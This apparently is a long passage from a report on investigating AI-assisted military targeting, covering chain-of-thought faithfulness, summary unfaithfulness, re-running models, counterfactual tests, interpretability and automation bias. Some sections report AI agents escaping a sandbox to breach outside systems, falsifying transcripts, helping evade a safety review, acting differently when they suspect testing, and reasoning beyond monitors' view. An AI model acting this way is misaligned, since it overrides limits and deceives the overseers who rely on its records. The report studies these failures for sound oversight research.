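Young did not test the summaries that providers display. A summary could omit an important detail, and nobody can tell whether it has without the raw text.

In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all showed ordinary users of their main reasoning models a summary instead of the raw reasoning. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, say a developer may want to withhold the raw text because competitors could train their own models on it and because it sometimes contains dangerous information. They audited what the three companies had disclosed by mid-October 2026 and recommend giving qualified outsiders access to the raw text. They also propose that companies publish measures of how readable and faithful the raw text is. No company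 yet reports all the measures they list.

The list does not include how long a provider keeps the raw text, which may be the most important point for an investigation that starts a year after a strike. That depends on the provider's terms and the military's contract, and a contract for classified work may differ a good deal from the terms that ordinary customers accept. A force that runs an open model on its own computers can save the raw reasoning itself, as Young did for every run.

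### Removing and corrupting steps

Hint tests show whether a model's written reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer. To test whether the reasoning itself affected the answer, researchers alter the text and check whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues used this method on Claude models in 2023.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested 16 models on up to six kinds of task, including maths, medical questions and deciding whether a film review was positive. They removed one sentence of the reasoning at a time and recorded how often the answer changed, which they call necessity. They also gave the model each sentence alone and recorded how often it still reached the same answer. They call this sufficiency, but here a high figure counts against the model, because it means that any one sentence would have done. Their overall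 score is

necessity × (1 − sufficiency).

OpenAI's o4-mini scored 0.883 × (1 − 0.016), or about 0.87, on film reviews. GPT-5.4 scored almost zero on the same reviews, because removing a sentence changed its answer 0.1 per cent of the time and a single sentence was enough to produce the same answer 98.2 per cent of the time. On medical questions, Claude Opus wrote what looked like a careful diagnosis, but removing any one step changed the answer less than 2 per cent of the time.

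Basu and Chakraborty then compared each model's accuracy with and without written reasoning, and sorted the results into three kinds:

| Kind of reasoning | Gain in accuracy from writing it out | How often removing a sentence changes the answer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | More than 20 points | More than 20 per cent | MiniMax-M2.5 on film reviews: 69 points, 37 per cent |
| Scaffolding | More than 20 points | 20 per cent or less | Kimi-K2.5 on maths: 94 points, 1 per cent |
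| Decorative | 20 points or less | 20 per cent or less | GPT-OSS-120B on film reviews: 6 points, 0.3 per cent |

Scaffolding is the most troublesome kind of written reasoning for an investigator because the model needs to write something to get the answer right, but no particular sentence explains the result.

"Decorative" seems too harsh a word for some of these cases. If an analyst gives three independent reasons for identifying a building as a barracks, removing one should leave the conclusion unchanged, even if the analyst relied on all three. The removal test can't distinguish this kind of redundancy from padding. A low score also doesn't mean that the text is misleading. Basu and Chakraborty found GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning on film reviews almost entirely unnecessary, but in Young's hint test the model named the hint that had swayed it 84.9 per cent of the time, the second-highest rate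 among the 12 models. The sentence naming the hint may or may not have affected the answer.

The same study found more hopeful results when evidence conflicted. On invented reviews with a single clear cue, removing a sentence changed Claude Opus's answer 3 per cent of the time. This rose to 35 per cent when the cues conflicted, as in a review that praised the story but criticised the acting. Two other models showed smaller rises. The warehouse folder also contained conflicting evidence, so reasoning about it might be more informative than reasoning about an obvious tank. Telling DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary made it write more steps, but raised necessity only from 14.1 to 15.4 per cent.

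Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested how a model responds to an error in its reasoning. They took questions that the model had answered correctly, corrupted one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue from there. The model could then ignore the error, notice and correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer. They used this method because a model that receives the edited reasoning in a fresh request can solve the problem again.

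Google's Gemma-2-9B followed the error more often on tasks it found harder. It did so in 3.9 per cent of cases on school maths, 22.3 per cent on general knowledge and 40.9 per cent on a set of hard reasoning puzzles. Its normal accuracy was 86.5 per cent on the school maths and 57.9 per cent on the puzzles. Jia and Mu had used different kinds of error on the maths questions, so they ran a fairer comparison with numerical errors only. The model followed these about 16 times as often in difficult multi-step arithmetic as in school maths.

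Human checkers thought the automatic labels counted some puzzle answers as following the error when the model had ignored it, so the 40.9 per cent may be too high. The trend still holds. It also appeared in a Llama model and, more weakly, in a third model specially trained in reasoning. All three models are small, with seven to nine billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

In these results, written reasoning is a better guide to a model's answer on hard tasks than on easy ones, where the model may reach its answer whatever the text contains. But a wrong step also does more damage on hard tasks, and it can come from outside the model. Jia and Mu compare their corrupted steps to false information from a search tool or another AI system, and an eleven-year-old database entry would fit that description equally well.

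### Telling which steps mattered

Even when some steps did affect the answer, a reader has to pick them out. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether this is possible from the text. They stopped a model at each step of a maths solution, let it finish 50 times from that point, and counted how often it reached its original answer. The importance of a step is the change in that proportion:

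importance = chance of the original answer with the step − chance before it.

In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup. That remark had no measurable effect. Later it wrote, in very similar words, that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. This step raised the chance of its final answer from about 52 to 94 per cent because it uncovered a wrong sign. The wording of the two remarks does not show which one was decisive.

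Du and colleagues then asked language models to find the important steps. Capable models did better than a simple baseline, but fell well short of the best result possible with such noisy measurements. A model trained specially for the job did fairly well on solutions that ended in a wrong answer and poorly on correct ones. That is mildly encouraging, since investigators usually arrive after something has gone wrong. But the training was possible because maths problems have known answers and a model can redo them with little compute. Training a similar critic for target nominations would require many past cases in which somebody had established the truth.

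This experiment used models as readers, so it does not show how well people would do. An experienced analyst could bring outside knowledge but would be more likely than a model to get bored. Small models wrote the solutions, and some of their reasoning ran to hundreds of steps.

### Summaries that change the source

Armed forces also use language models to summarize intelligence reports, and the reader's main concern is whether the summary matches its source. Models can invent details, but *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studied a different problem, in which a model changes or drops a claim that is in the document because the claim conflicts with what the model learned in training.

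They wrote 940 pairs of documents. The two documents in a pair had the same layout and tone, but one made a claim that models tend to accept and the other made a conflicting claim. Both presented the claim as the conclusion of a large study. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, and the model was free to add a separate note that the claim was wrong. The researchers then calculated

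faithfulness gap = faithful summaries of agreeable claims (%) − faithful summaries of conflicting claims (%).

All 22 model versions showed a gap, from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Larger models generally had larger gaps than smaller ones in the same family. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap and faithfully summarised only 66.7 per cent of the conflicting documents. The training stage in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers widened the gap most.

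These figures count both failures that a reader would notice and failures that nobody would. On documents about health, science and social bias, Claude's most common failure was to refuse the task, which any officer would see. On the same subjects, a 70-billion-parameter version of the open model Tulu-3 reversed the claim without any signal in 46.9 per cent of its summaries of the conflicting documents, so an officer who had only such a summary would believe the opposite of what the source reported.

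Asking the larger models to reason first made their results worse, with Llama-3.1-70B's gap growing from 26.1 to 40.7 points. In GPT-4o's unfaithful cases, the reasoning usually covered the document's structure and style but not whether the claim was true, so a reader could not have detected the change from it. DeepSeek-V3 did much better, with reasoning that engaged neutrally with the source in 81.3 per cent of cases.

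The documents were artificial and many of the claims were false, so the rate in real intelligence work could be much lower. The effect also seems to depend on a confident prior belief. On political and moral questions, where the models had none, nearly all direct summaries were faithful. A model is unlikely to have a prior belief about who leases an obscure warehouse, so the danger is probably greater with reports that contradict something widely known, such as a report that a famous air base has closed. These reports can be wrong, but when they are right, a commander needs them most.

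The summary and its reasoning can therefore agree with each other and both misstate the source, so an investigator cannot use one to check the other.

### Hard tasks and newer models

There is still a good case for reading the reasoning. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that this misses some misbehaviour, as does every known method of overseeing AI. Incomplete reasoning can still contain a useful clue. In Young's test, even the lowest-scoring model acknowledged the hint in about four out of ten answers that the hint had influenced.

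A model's written reasoning is most likely to be informative when the model cannot do the task without it. Du and colleagues cite 2025 work which found that reasoning tends to be faithful in such cases. Their own results fit this finding, since solutions to hard competition problems almost always contained at least one step that changed the likely answer, while solutions to easy problems often contained none. Models also seem to have found deliberate omission difficult until recently. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had trouble controlling what they wrote in their reasoning. This result is reassuring about deliberate concealment, but less so about influences that never entered the text.

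But a task that was hard for last year's model may be easy for this year's. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how hard a maths problem each model could solve without writing out any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI itself reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra. Google DeepMind also found its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than past models, but described its reasoning as still legible and informative.

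Researchers expect this to continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better initial training and some design changes let a model do more without written reasoning. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which drew on 25 expert interviews, concluded that current methods largely work but depend on properties that are likely to weaken. By December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had found some of those properties weakening faster than they had expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

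Developers could slow the decline by changing how they train models. When Jia and colleagues trained several small models in a way that discouraged them from going straight from prompt to answer and bypassing their written reasoning, the models' use of planted hints and other tricks became easier to see in that reasoning. It is unclear whether this would work for the largest models, or whether companies would accept any loss of performance.

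For military users, the trend matters most in routine work. A person could read the warehouse folder and reach a view in a few minutes. If their skill at maths carries over to this work, the newest models can probably do the same without writing anything down. Their written reasoning may therefore be least informative about the ordinary target reviews that armed forces most want to speed up.

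## Tests of re-running a model and of explanations made afterwards

A model's written reasoning may leave out what determined its answer, but an investigator who has the model can experiment on it. In one version of the warehouse case, a single language model read the whole target folder, including the food distributor's lease, and recommended a strike. The simplest experiment is re-running, or giving the same system the same inputs again to see whether it returns the same output. A match would suggest that the investigator has the right model and inputs, but it would not explain why the model recommended a strike.

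### What re-running needs

Software around the model usually assembles the request from several sources, and any of them may have changed since the strike.

| What the investigator needs | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The exact model version | The supplier has updated the model, and the new version gives the lease more weight |
| The whole prompt, including standing instructions that users never see | The investigator leaves out an instruction to give priority to supply targets |
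| The documents that the software retrieved | A search tool passed the model ten pages of a forty-page folder, and the lease was not among them |
| The settings, such as how much randomness the software allowed | The model recommends a strike more or less often than it did at the time |
| The results from other tools | Engineers have retrained the image classifier, which now scores the building 0.70 instead of 0.88 |
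| The state of live databases at that moment | Somebody has corrected the eleven-year-old entry, so the model now reads "food warehouse" |

Staff ought to fix a wrong database entry straight after a mistaken strike, but unless they save a copy of the database first, nobody can reproduce the error by re-running the model.

### Why identical requests can get different answers

Even with everything in the table, the model may answer differently the second time, usually because of sampling. A language model calculates a raw number for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in the text. The software divides each raw number by the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is, and converts the results into probabilities with the same formula that an image classifier uses for its scores. It then picks a token at random using those probabilities. Suppose the decisive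 choice is between "strike" and "hold", and the raw number for "strike" is 1 higher. The software picks "strike" 73 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, and 88 per cent of the time at 0.5. At zero it always picks the token with the highest raw number, so the answer should never vary.

In practice, a model can give different answers to the same request even at temperature zero, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed in September 2025. The lab sent an open model, Qwen3-235B, the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. After that, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

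Rounding causes the differences between runs. A computer that keeps three significant digits turns 1,230 + 23.4 into 1,250, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chips split up the sums. A busy server may therefore produce slightly different raw numbers from a quiet one. When two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the text may diverge because each token depends on the ones before it.

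The lab rewrote the affected operations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. This made the system slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, though the lab had not tried very hard to speed up the new version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, built on this work. Investigators would still need matching hardware and software versions, because the same calculation can give different results on different ones.

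A force has to install the fix before the strike, because an investigator who switches it on a year later will get the same answer every time, but not necessarily the one the original server gave under its original load. If the original output survives, the investigator can instead feed that text back through the model and read off the probability of each token. Rounding could have changed the decision if "strike" and "hold" were almost equally probable, but not if "strike" had a probability of 99.9 per cent.

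The variation can have much worse consequences when a model takes a long series of actions by itself. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. If every run had the same chance of going wrong, there would be a 79 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong in one repeat of the test, and about a 31 per cent chance (0.79⁵) of seeing nothing wrong in five. One harmless re-run of a targeting system is therefore very weak evidence that the system was not at fault.

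### When the model has left service

An investigator needs the model to do any of this, but a military may replace a model quickly for reasons unrelated to any strike. Claude was part of the Maven Smart System until 2026. Anthropic wanted its contract to restrict the use of its models for mass surveillance of US citizens and for fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being free to use them for "all lawful purposes". After talks broke down, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told reporters in September 2026 that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago".

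Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said a month later that the change had not affected operations. Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, adds that the department now uses models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and others, and that the users who build applications choose among them. The change could still have a large effect on an inquiry, even if Sankar is right about operations. If Claude helped to prepare a strike early in 2026, giving the same folder to Maven's current models would test a different system. For later strikes, an investigator will first have to find out which model the application was using on the day.

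It is not publicly known whether the Pentagon, Palantir or Anthropic kept the exact version of the model that Maven ran, or its prompts, settings and logs. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but that promise may not cover the special versions it makes for national-security customers. A re-run would also need the original prompts and retrieved documents, which cannot be recovered from the weights. The Pentagon and Anthropic are now opposing each other in court, which could make it harder for them to cooperate with an inquiry but also gives both a reason to keep evidence.

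When investigators cannot query a model, they may have to rely mostly on records of its work, as they did after an incident at OpenAI. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test there escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes METR's report that the investigators could not query the main model involved and that, according to OpenAI, its own researchers couldn't either. The investigators relied mostly on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, and it could not rule out that it had missed better forgeries. With access to the model, the investigators could at least have checked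 whether it tended to behave as the transcripts described.

Complete records allow people to correct a failed search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The company later discovered that the scan had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth case from seven months before. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

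### Changing one fact at a time

When the model and its inputs have survived, an investigator can go beyond repeating the request. Counterfactual testing means changing one thing in the input and measuring how often the output changes. Here is how it might work on the warehouse folder, with invented results:

1. Run the model 100 times on the folder exactly as it was. The model recommends a strike 70 times.
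2. Copy the folder, change the date of the database entry from eleven years ago to last month, and run the model another 100 times. It recommends a strike 72 times.
3. Delete the entry from a fresh copy and run the model 100 times more. It recommends a strike 20 times.
4. Compare the rates, allowing for chance. With n runs of each version, the margin of error on the difference between rates p₁ and p₂ is about 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n).

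Changing the entry's date changed the result by 2 points, give or take 13, so the date may have no effect. Deleting the entry changed it by 50 points, give or take 12. This model evidently relies heavily on the entry but little on its age. That would be a serious finding about the system and whoever approved it, because anyone could have run the same test before the war.

It is weaker evidence about the morning of the strike. The model recommends a strike 20 times in 100 even without the entry, and the original run might have been one of those cases. The figures do set a limit, however. If only 20 runs in 100 would have led to a recommendation without the entry, at least 50 of the 70 recommendations must have depended on it. The probability that the entry was decisive in the original run is therefore at least

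(0.70 − 0.20) / 0.70 ≈ 71 per cent,

before allowing for the margin of error. This might persuade a civil court, which asks what is more likely than not, but it is well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. It also concerns only the model. Whether the officer would have approved the strike without the recommendation is a separate question.

If the force had been running the system at temperature zero with the batching fix, each version of the folder would produce a single answer, so the investigator could say definitely whether deleting the entry changed the original recommendation. But a trivial edit, such as putting a heading in capitals, might also change a close decision, so the investigator would need to try several such edits for comparison.

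Edits can also mislead in other ways. If the entry's date is changed to last month but an attached memo still describes the entry as years old, the model's output may change because of the contradiction rather than the new date. And if the trucks and the entry are each enough to produce the recommendation, deleting only one won't change it, so the investigator has to try deleting both.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues automated this kind of investigation in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026). Their software collects 30 responses to each of many thousands of prompts, and a language model searches them for unexpected behaviour. An AI agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments on each case, editing the prompt and measuring how the rate of the behaviour changes. A separate model judges whether the results support the proposed explanation.

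In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", which did not match how the code used them. When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. In another case, a model helped an employee get around a safety review, and the experiments traced this to a standing instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold". A targeting officer would probably never see an instruction like that.

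An investigation cost one or two dollars, so an inquiry could probably afford to run thousands of these experiments. Karvonen and colleagues treated an edit as changing the behaviour if it moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no real effect if it moved it by 15 or less. They did not treat the written explanations as established fact, because many were probably incomplete or partly wrong. They also filtered out cases in which small changes of wording altered the output for no apparent reason, such as a character in a story becoming Anna instead of Sarah. An inquiry cannot choose its cases, and the strike recommendation it has to explain might be just as sensitive to small changes of wording.

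### Feature attribution

Researchers developed tools to explain simpler classifiers before they ran such experiments on language models. Feature attribution gives each part of the input a number for how much it contributed to the output. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, makes many altered copies of an input, for example by greying out patches of an image. It records the classifier's score for each copy and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, uses the Shapley value from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that feature is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features. SHAP usually has to approximate this average.

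The importance assigned to each feature depends on the explanation method. Suppose a classifier flags any building that has trucks or a fence, and a warehouse has both. Removing either feature alone doesn't change the result, so a simple removal test gives both a score of zero. SHAP gives each a score of one half because it averages over the orders in which the features can be added, and only the first one added changes the result.

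These explanations also depend on the analyst's choice of comparison. For a weighted sum such as the warehouse's original ranking score, SHAP normally calculates a feature's contribution as its weight times the difference between its value and the average value. The database entry had a weight of 0.3 and a value of 0.95. If the average value on that day's list was 0.60, the entry added 0.3 × (0.95 − 0.60), or about 0.1, to the warehouse's score. If the warehouse was compared only with other listed depots, and they also averaged 0.95, the entry added nothing. Opposing lawyers could therefore each present a correct calculation that supported their case.

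Krishna and colleagues found in 2022 that popular attribution methods often disagreed in practice, and that the people using them had no principled way to resolve the disagreements. In 2020, Slack and colleagues had shown that a dishonest developer could fool two such methods, LIME and SHAP, which test a model on altered copies of its inputs. They built classifiers that discriminated by race on real data but not on the altered copies, which looked unnatural enough to tell apart, so the explanations pointed to harmless features.

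These methods can still help with an image classifier, especially if an investigator checks their results by editing the image. For language models, many researchers now experiment with changes to the prompt, examine the model's internal activity, or study the model's own explanation of its output.

### The model's own account

An investigator could also ask the model afterwards why it recommended the strike. The model would generate a new answer from the folder and its earlier output, and that answer would not necessarily reflect what produced the recommendation.

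Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour better. They showed each model one of its earlier responses and asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would have changed it. Training improved the predictions considerably, and the improvement carried over to new kinds of prompt. But one small model, trained on data about another, predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. They found no sign that a model had inside knowledge of its own workings, though earlier studies had produced mixed results.

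Training models to give full explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weaker AI readers predict the model's behavior, but misled stronger ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong. An investigator should therefore test a model's account of itself, much as they would test a suggestion from a well-informed outsider.

### Looking inside the model

A language model produces long lists of internal numbers, called activations, as it processes text. Interpretability tools are meant to turn these into something people can understand. Investigators can use these tools even if nobody stored the activations at the time of the strike, because anyone with the model and the exact text can recalculate them, apart from small rounding differences.

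*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses two models. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards them for reconstructions close to the original. Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model's activations indicated that it believed it was being tested, although it had not said so. The researchers supported these findings with other methods.

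Karvonen and colleagues tested whether this tool and two others helped explain ordinary behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and a proposed edit, and estimated whether the edit would change what the model had done. It did no better with any of the tools than with the transcript alone. Replacing it with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same result. The tools' output usually mentioned both the feature in question and the behaviour, but hardly ever linked them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the written descriptions of activations explicitly stated the cause only 0.6 per cent of the time. For the warehouse folder, such a tool might report that the model had represented a lease, a depot and a strike, all of which the investigator would already know about from reading the file.

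Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the test covered only questions that someone could settle by editing the prompt, and that interpretability tools are most valuable for other questions. An investigator might want to know, for example, whether the model had treated a real folder as a training exercise.

Researchers have studied a similar question by altering activations directly. Henry describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in all 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, but said in more than 80 of them that it suspected a test. When Anthropic's researchers adjusted the activations that seemed to represent this suspicion, the model voiced it less often and, under some adjustments, misbehaved up to 8 or 9 per cent of the time. Random adjustments did not have this effect. This counterfactual test inside the model is more persuasive than a description of the activations because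 it shows that altering them changes the model's behaviour. Like the experiments on the folder, it reveals a tendency but leaves some doubt about any single run.

Specialists disagree about how much these tools will be able to explain. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata offers the working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Knowing what each neuron responds to would not be enough to explain one recommendation, which may involve a great many of them. Google DeepMind's team was less optimistic in December 2025. Smith explains in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole models towards solving specific practical problems.

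Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team used to focus on fully understanding a model's mechanisms and now prioritizes work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One aim is to monitor activations better, in case reading a model's written reasoning catches fewer problems in future. Lindsey also sees a growing need for "forensic investigation" after incidents in which AI systems directed cyber exploits at real people and systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. These investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which details of the situation drove its decision. An investigator of the warehouse strike would want to know the same things.

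For now, Karvonen and colleagues' results suggest that the output of an interpretability tool is poor evidence of a cause by itself, although it may help an investigator decide what to test. These methods also require the model's weights. If the developer of a closed model does not share them, its own staff would have to carry out the examination, and the developer may have a lot to lose from the result.

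## Experiments with people and military staffs who use AI advice

An investigator can re-run a saved model thousands of times, but usually has only a log of clicks and the officer's memory to reconstruct why the officer approved its recommendation. The value of this evidence depends on whether people check AI advice and whether they can explain afterwards why they accepted it. Researchers have tested both on civilians, and have begun to test whether military participants check the advice.

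### Who changes their mind when an AI disagrees

Automation bias is hard to measure in real operations because nobody knows what the officer would have decided without the machine. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) addressed this by asking people for an answer both before and after the advice. They surveyed about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The Russian and Chinese samples included only people in cities.

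Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds, each with 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly obscured aircraft. A supposed teammate, either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, then suggested an answer. The researchers described the teammate as extensively tested or as still in testing, and decided at random whether the suggestion would be right. Participants could keep their first answer or switch. In some rounds they received no suggestion, and their first answer stood.

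People switched in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate varied with their knowledge and experience of AI. Those with the least background switched 20 per cent of the time, those with a moderate amount 25 per cent, and those with the most 16 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it. The rate with AI advice also varied with skill at the task. People who got every practice aircraft wrong switched more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score.

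Switching was sometimes reasonable. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, and guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who is more or less guessing has good reason to listen to a supposedly well-tested system. The switching rates therefore measure how much the advice influenced participants, and only some of that influence was automation bias.

The design may be more useful to an investigator than the percentages. Each round with advice recorded the first answer, the advice and the final answer, so anyone can see whether the person changed their mind after the advice. In the warehouse case, the officer saw the ranking and the summary before forming a view, so even a perfect log of the approval could not show what the officer would have thought without them. Software could ask for a provisional judgment before showing its advice, though this would take some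 extra time.

### West Point cadets

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets were better at the task to begin with, getting 77 per cent of the practice aircraft right, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians.

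The analysis used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, and civilians in 9.0 per cent. But the AI was right in many of these rounds, so there was no bad advice to follow. Kahn and colleagues estimate that in rounds with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after adjusting for practice scores, AI background and other differences.

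They also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice about as often as civilians did, in 44.4 per cent of rounds compared with 45.1 per cent. These figures are probably too high. The paper says the analysis is limited to rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, but it seems to include nearly all the easy rounds with AI advice. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of every nine rounds, there should have been about 524 such rounds, and the analysis covers 516. If it includes rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant, a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, received AI advice that matched and kept the answer would count as having rejected the advice.

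The cadets switched 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing, whereas the young civilians made almost no distinction. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust, which it would be in real life if the description were true. In the experiment, the researchers had set the correctness of the advice at random, so the description gave no information about it. People might trust a fielded system with a reassuring label just as much, even if it were unreliable.

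Military training may not have caused the difference. The cadets volunteered for a small amount of course credit, the civilians had taken part three years earlier, and the two groups may have differed in motivation. The cadets were also students rather than experienced officers, and they spent about 12 minutes on a survey with no lives at stake. Both groups committed to an answer before they saw the advice, which may well have made them less willing to defer to it.

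The experiment also could not detect errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the system raised no alert. The warehouse officer made this kind of error when approving the strike without knowing about the food distributor's lease, which the summary had left out.

More accurate software may make such errors harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which Lyell and Coiera found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An officer who has seen 200 good nominations in a row has less reason to open the folder for the next one. Total errors may still fall, but an investigator should not treat a system's good record as evidence that a person checked its recommendation carefully.

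### What explanations do to the people who read them

Neither aircraft experiment showed participants the AI's reasons. The evidence on explanations comes mostly from civilians doing ordinary tasks. In 2021 Bansal and colleagues asked people to judge the tone of product reviews and answer questions from a law-school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong, and did not improve their decisions compared with seeing only the AI's answer and its confidence.

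Explanations can improve decisions if they make the advice easier to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that people relied less on wrong advice about difficult mazes when the explanation let them check the route much faster than they could solve the maze. A paragraph of argument rarely allows such quick checking. According to the warehouse summary, fresh imagery confirmed military activity, which gave the officer a reason to agree but no quick way to check the claim.

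Another approach is to make people think before they see the advice. In a 2021 experiment, Buçinca and colleagues had some participants decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, and made others wait for it or ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but participants liked them least. Kahn and colleagues say that the most effective designs encourage users to verify outputs independently. They also warn that explanations that are simplistic or demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people with little background in AI.

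An explanation on the screen can also mislead a later inquiry. An officer who is asked months afterwards why the target seemed lawful may repeat the explanation as their own reason, even if they did not weigh it at the time.

### Reasons for choices people did not make

People can explain choices they never made. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

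Participants noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time. Including swaps that people claimed afterwards to have noticed raised the total to about a quarter. People who had unlimited time to look at the faces noticed more swaps than those who had two or five seconds. Participants who missed a swap often gave specific reasons for a choice they had not made. One man said that he liked the woman's earrings, though the woman he had actually chosen wore none. The researchers compared these explanations with those for genuine choices and found no clear difference in how emotional, detailed or certain they were. They called the effect choice blindness.

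The effect extends to opinions. In 2012 Hall, Johansson and Strandberg asked 160 people to rate moral statements on a trick clipboard, which then reversed the meaning of two of the statements. When participants went back over their answers, 69 per cent accepted at least one of the reversals, and many argued for the opposite of their original view. Strandberg and colleagues later found that false feedback about political opinions could shift people's attitudes for at least a week, and that the shift was larger when people had given arguments for the false answer.

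Cochran and colleagues showed in 2016 that when researchers altered people's own accounts of an event, most people didn't notice, and some later remembered the altered version. Of these findings, this one is the closest to an investigation, because witnesses often read earlier statements before they testify.

### Testimony months after a strike

Suppose an inquiry interviews the warehouse officer eight months after the strike. The officer has approved hundreds of targets since and barely remembers this one, so the interviewer hands over the file. The officer reads the line about fresh imagery and says the imagery was the deciding reason. That may be true, but an officer who had approved the warehouse because it was near the top of the list, with forty more targets waiting, could sincerely give the same answer. The choice-blindness results suggest that the detail and confidence of the account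 would help little in telling the two cases apart.

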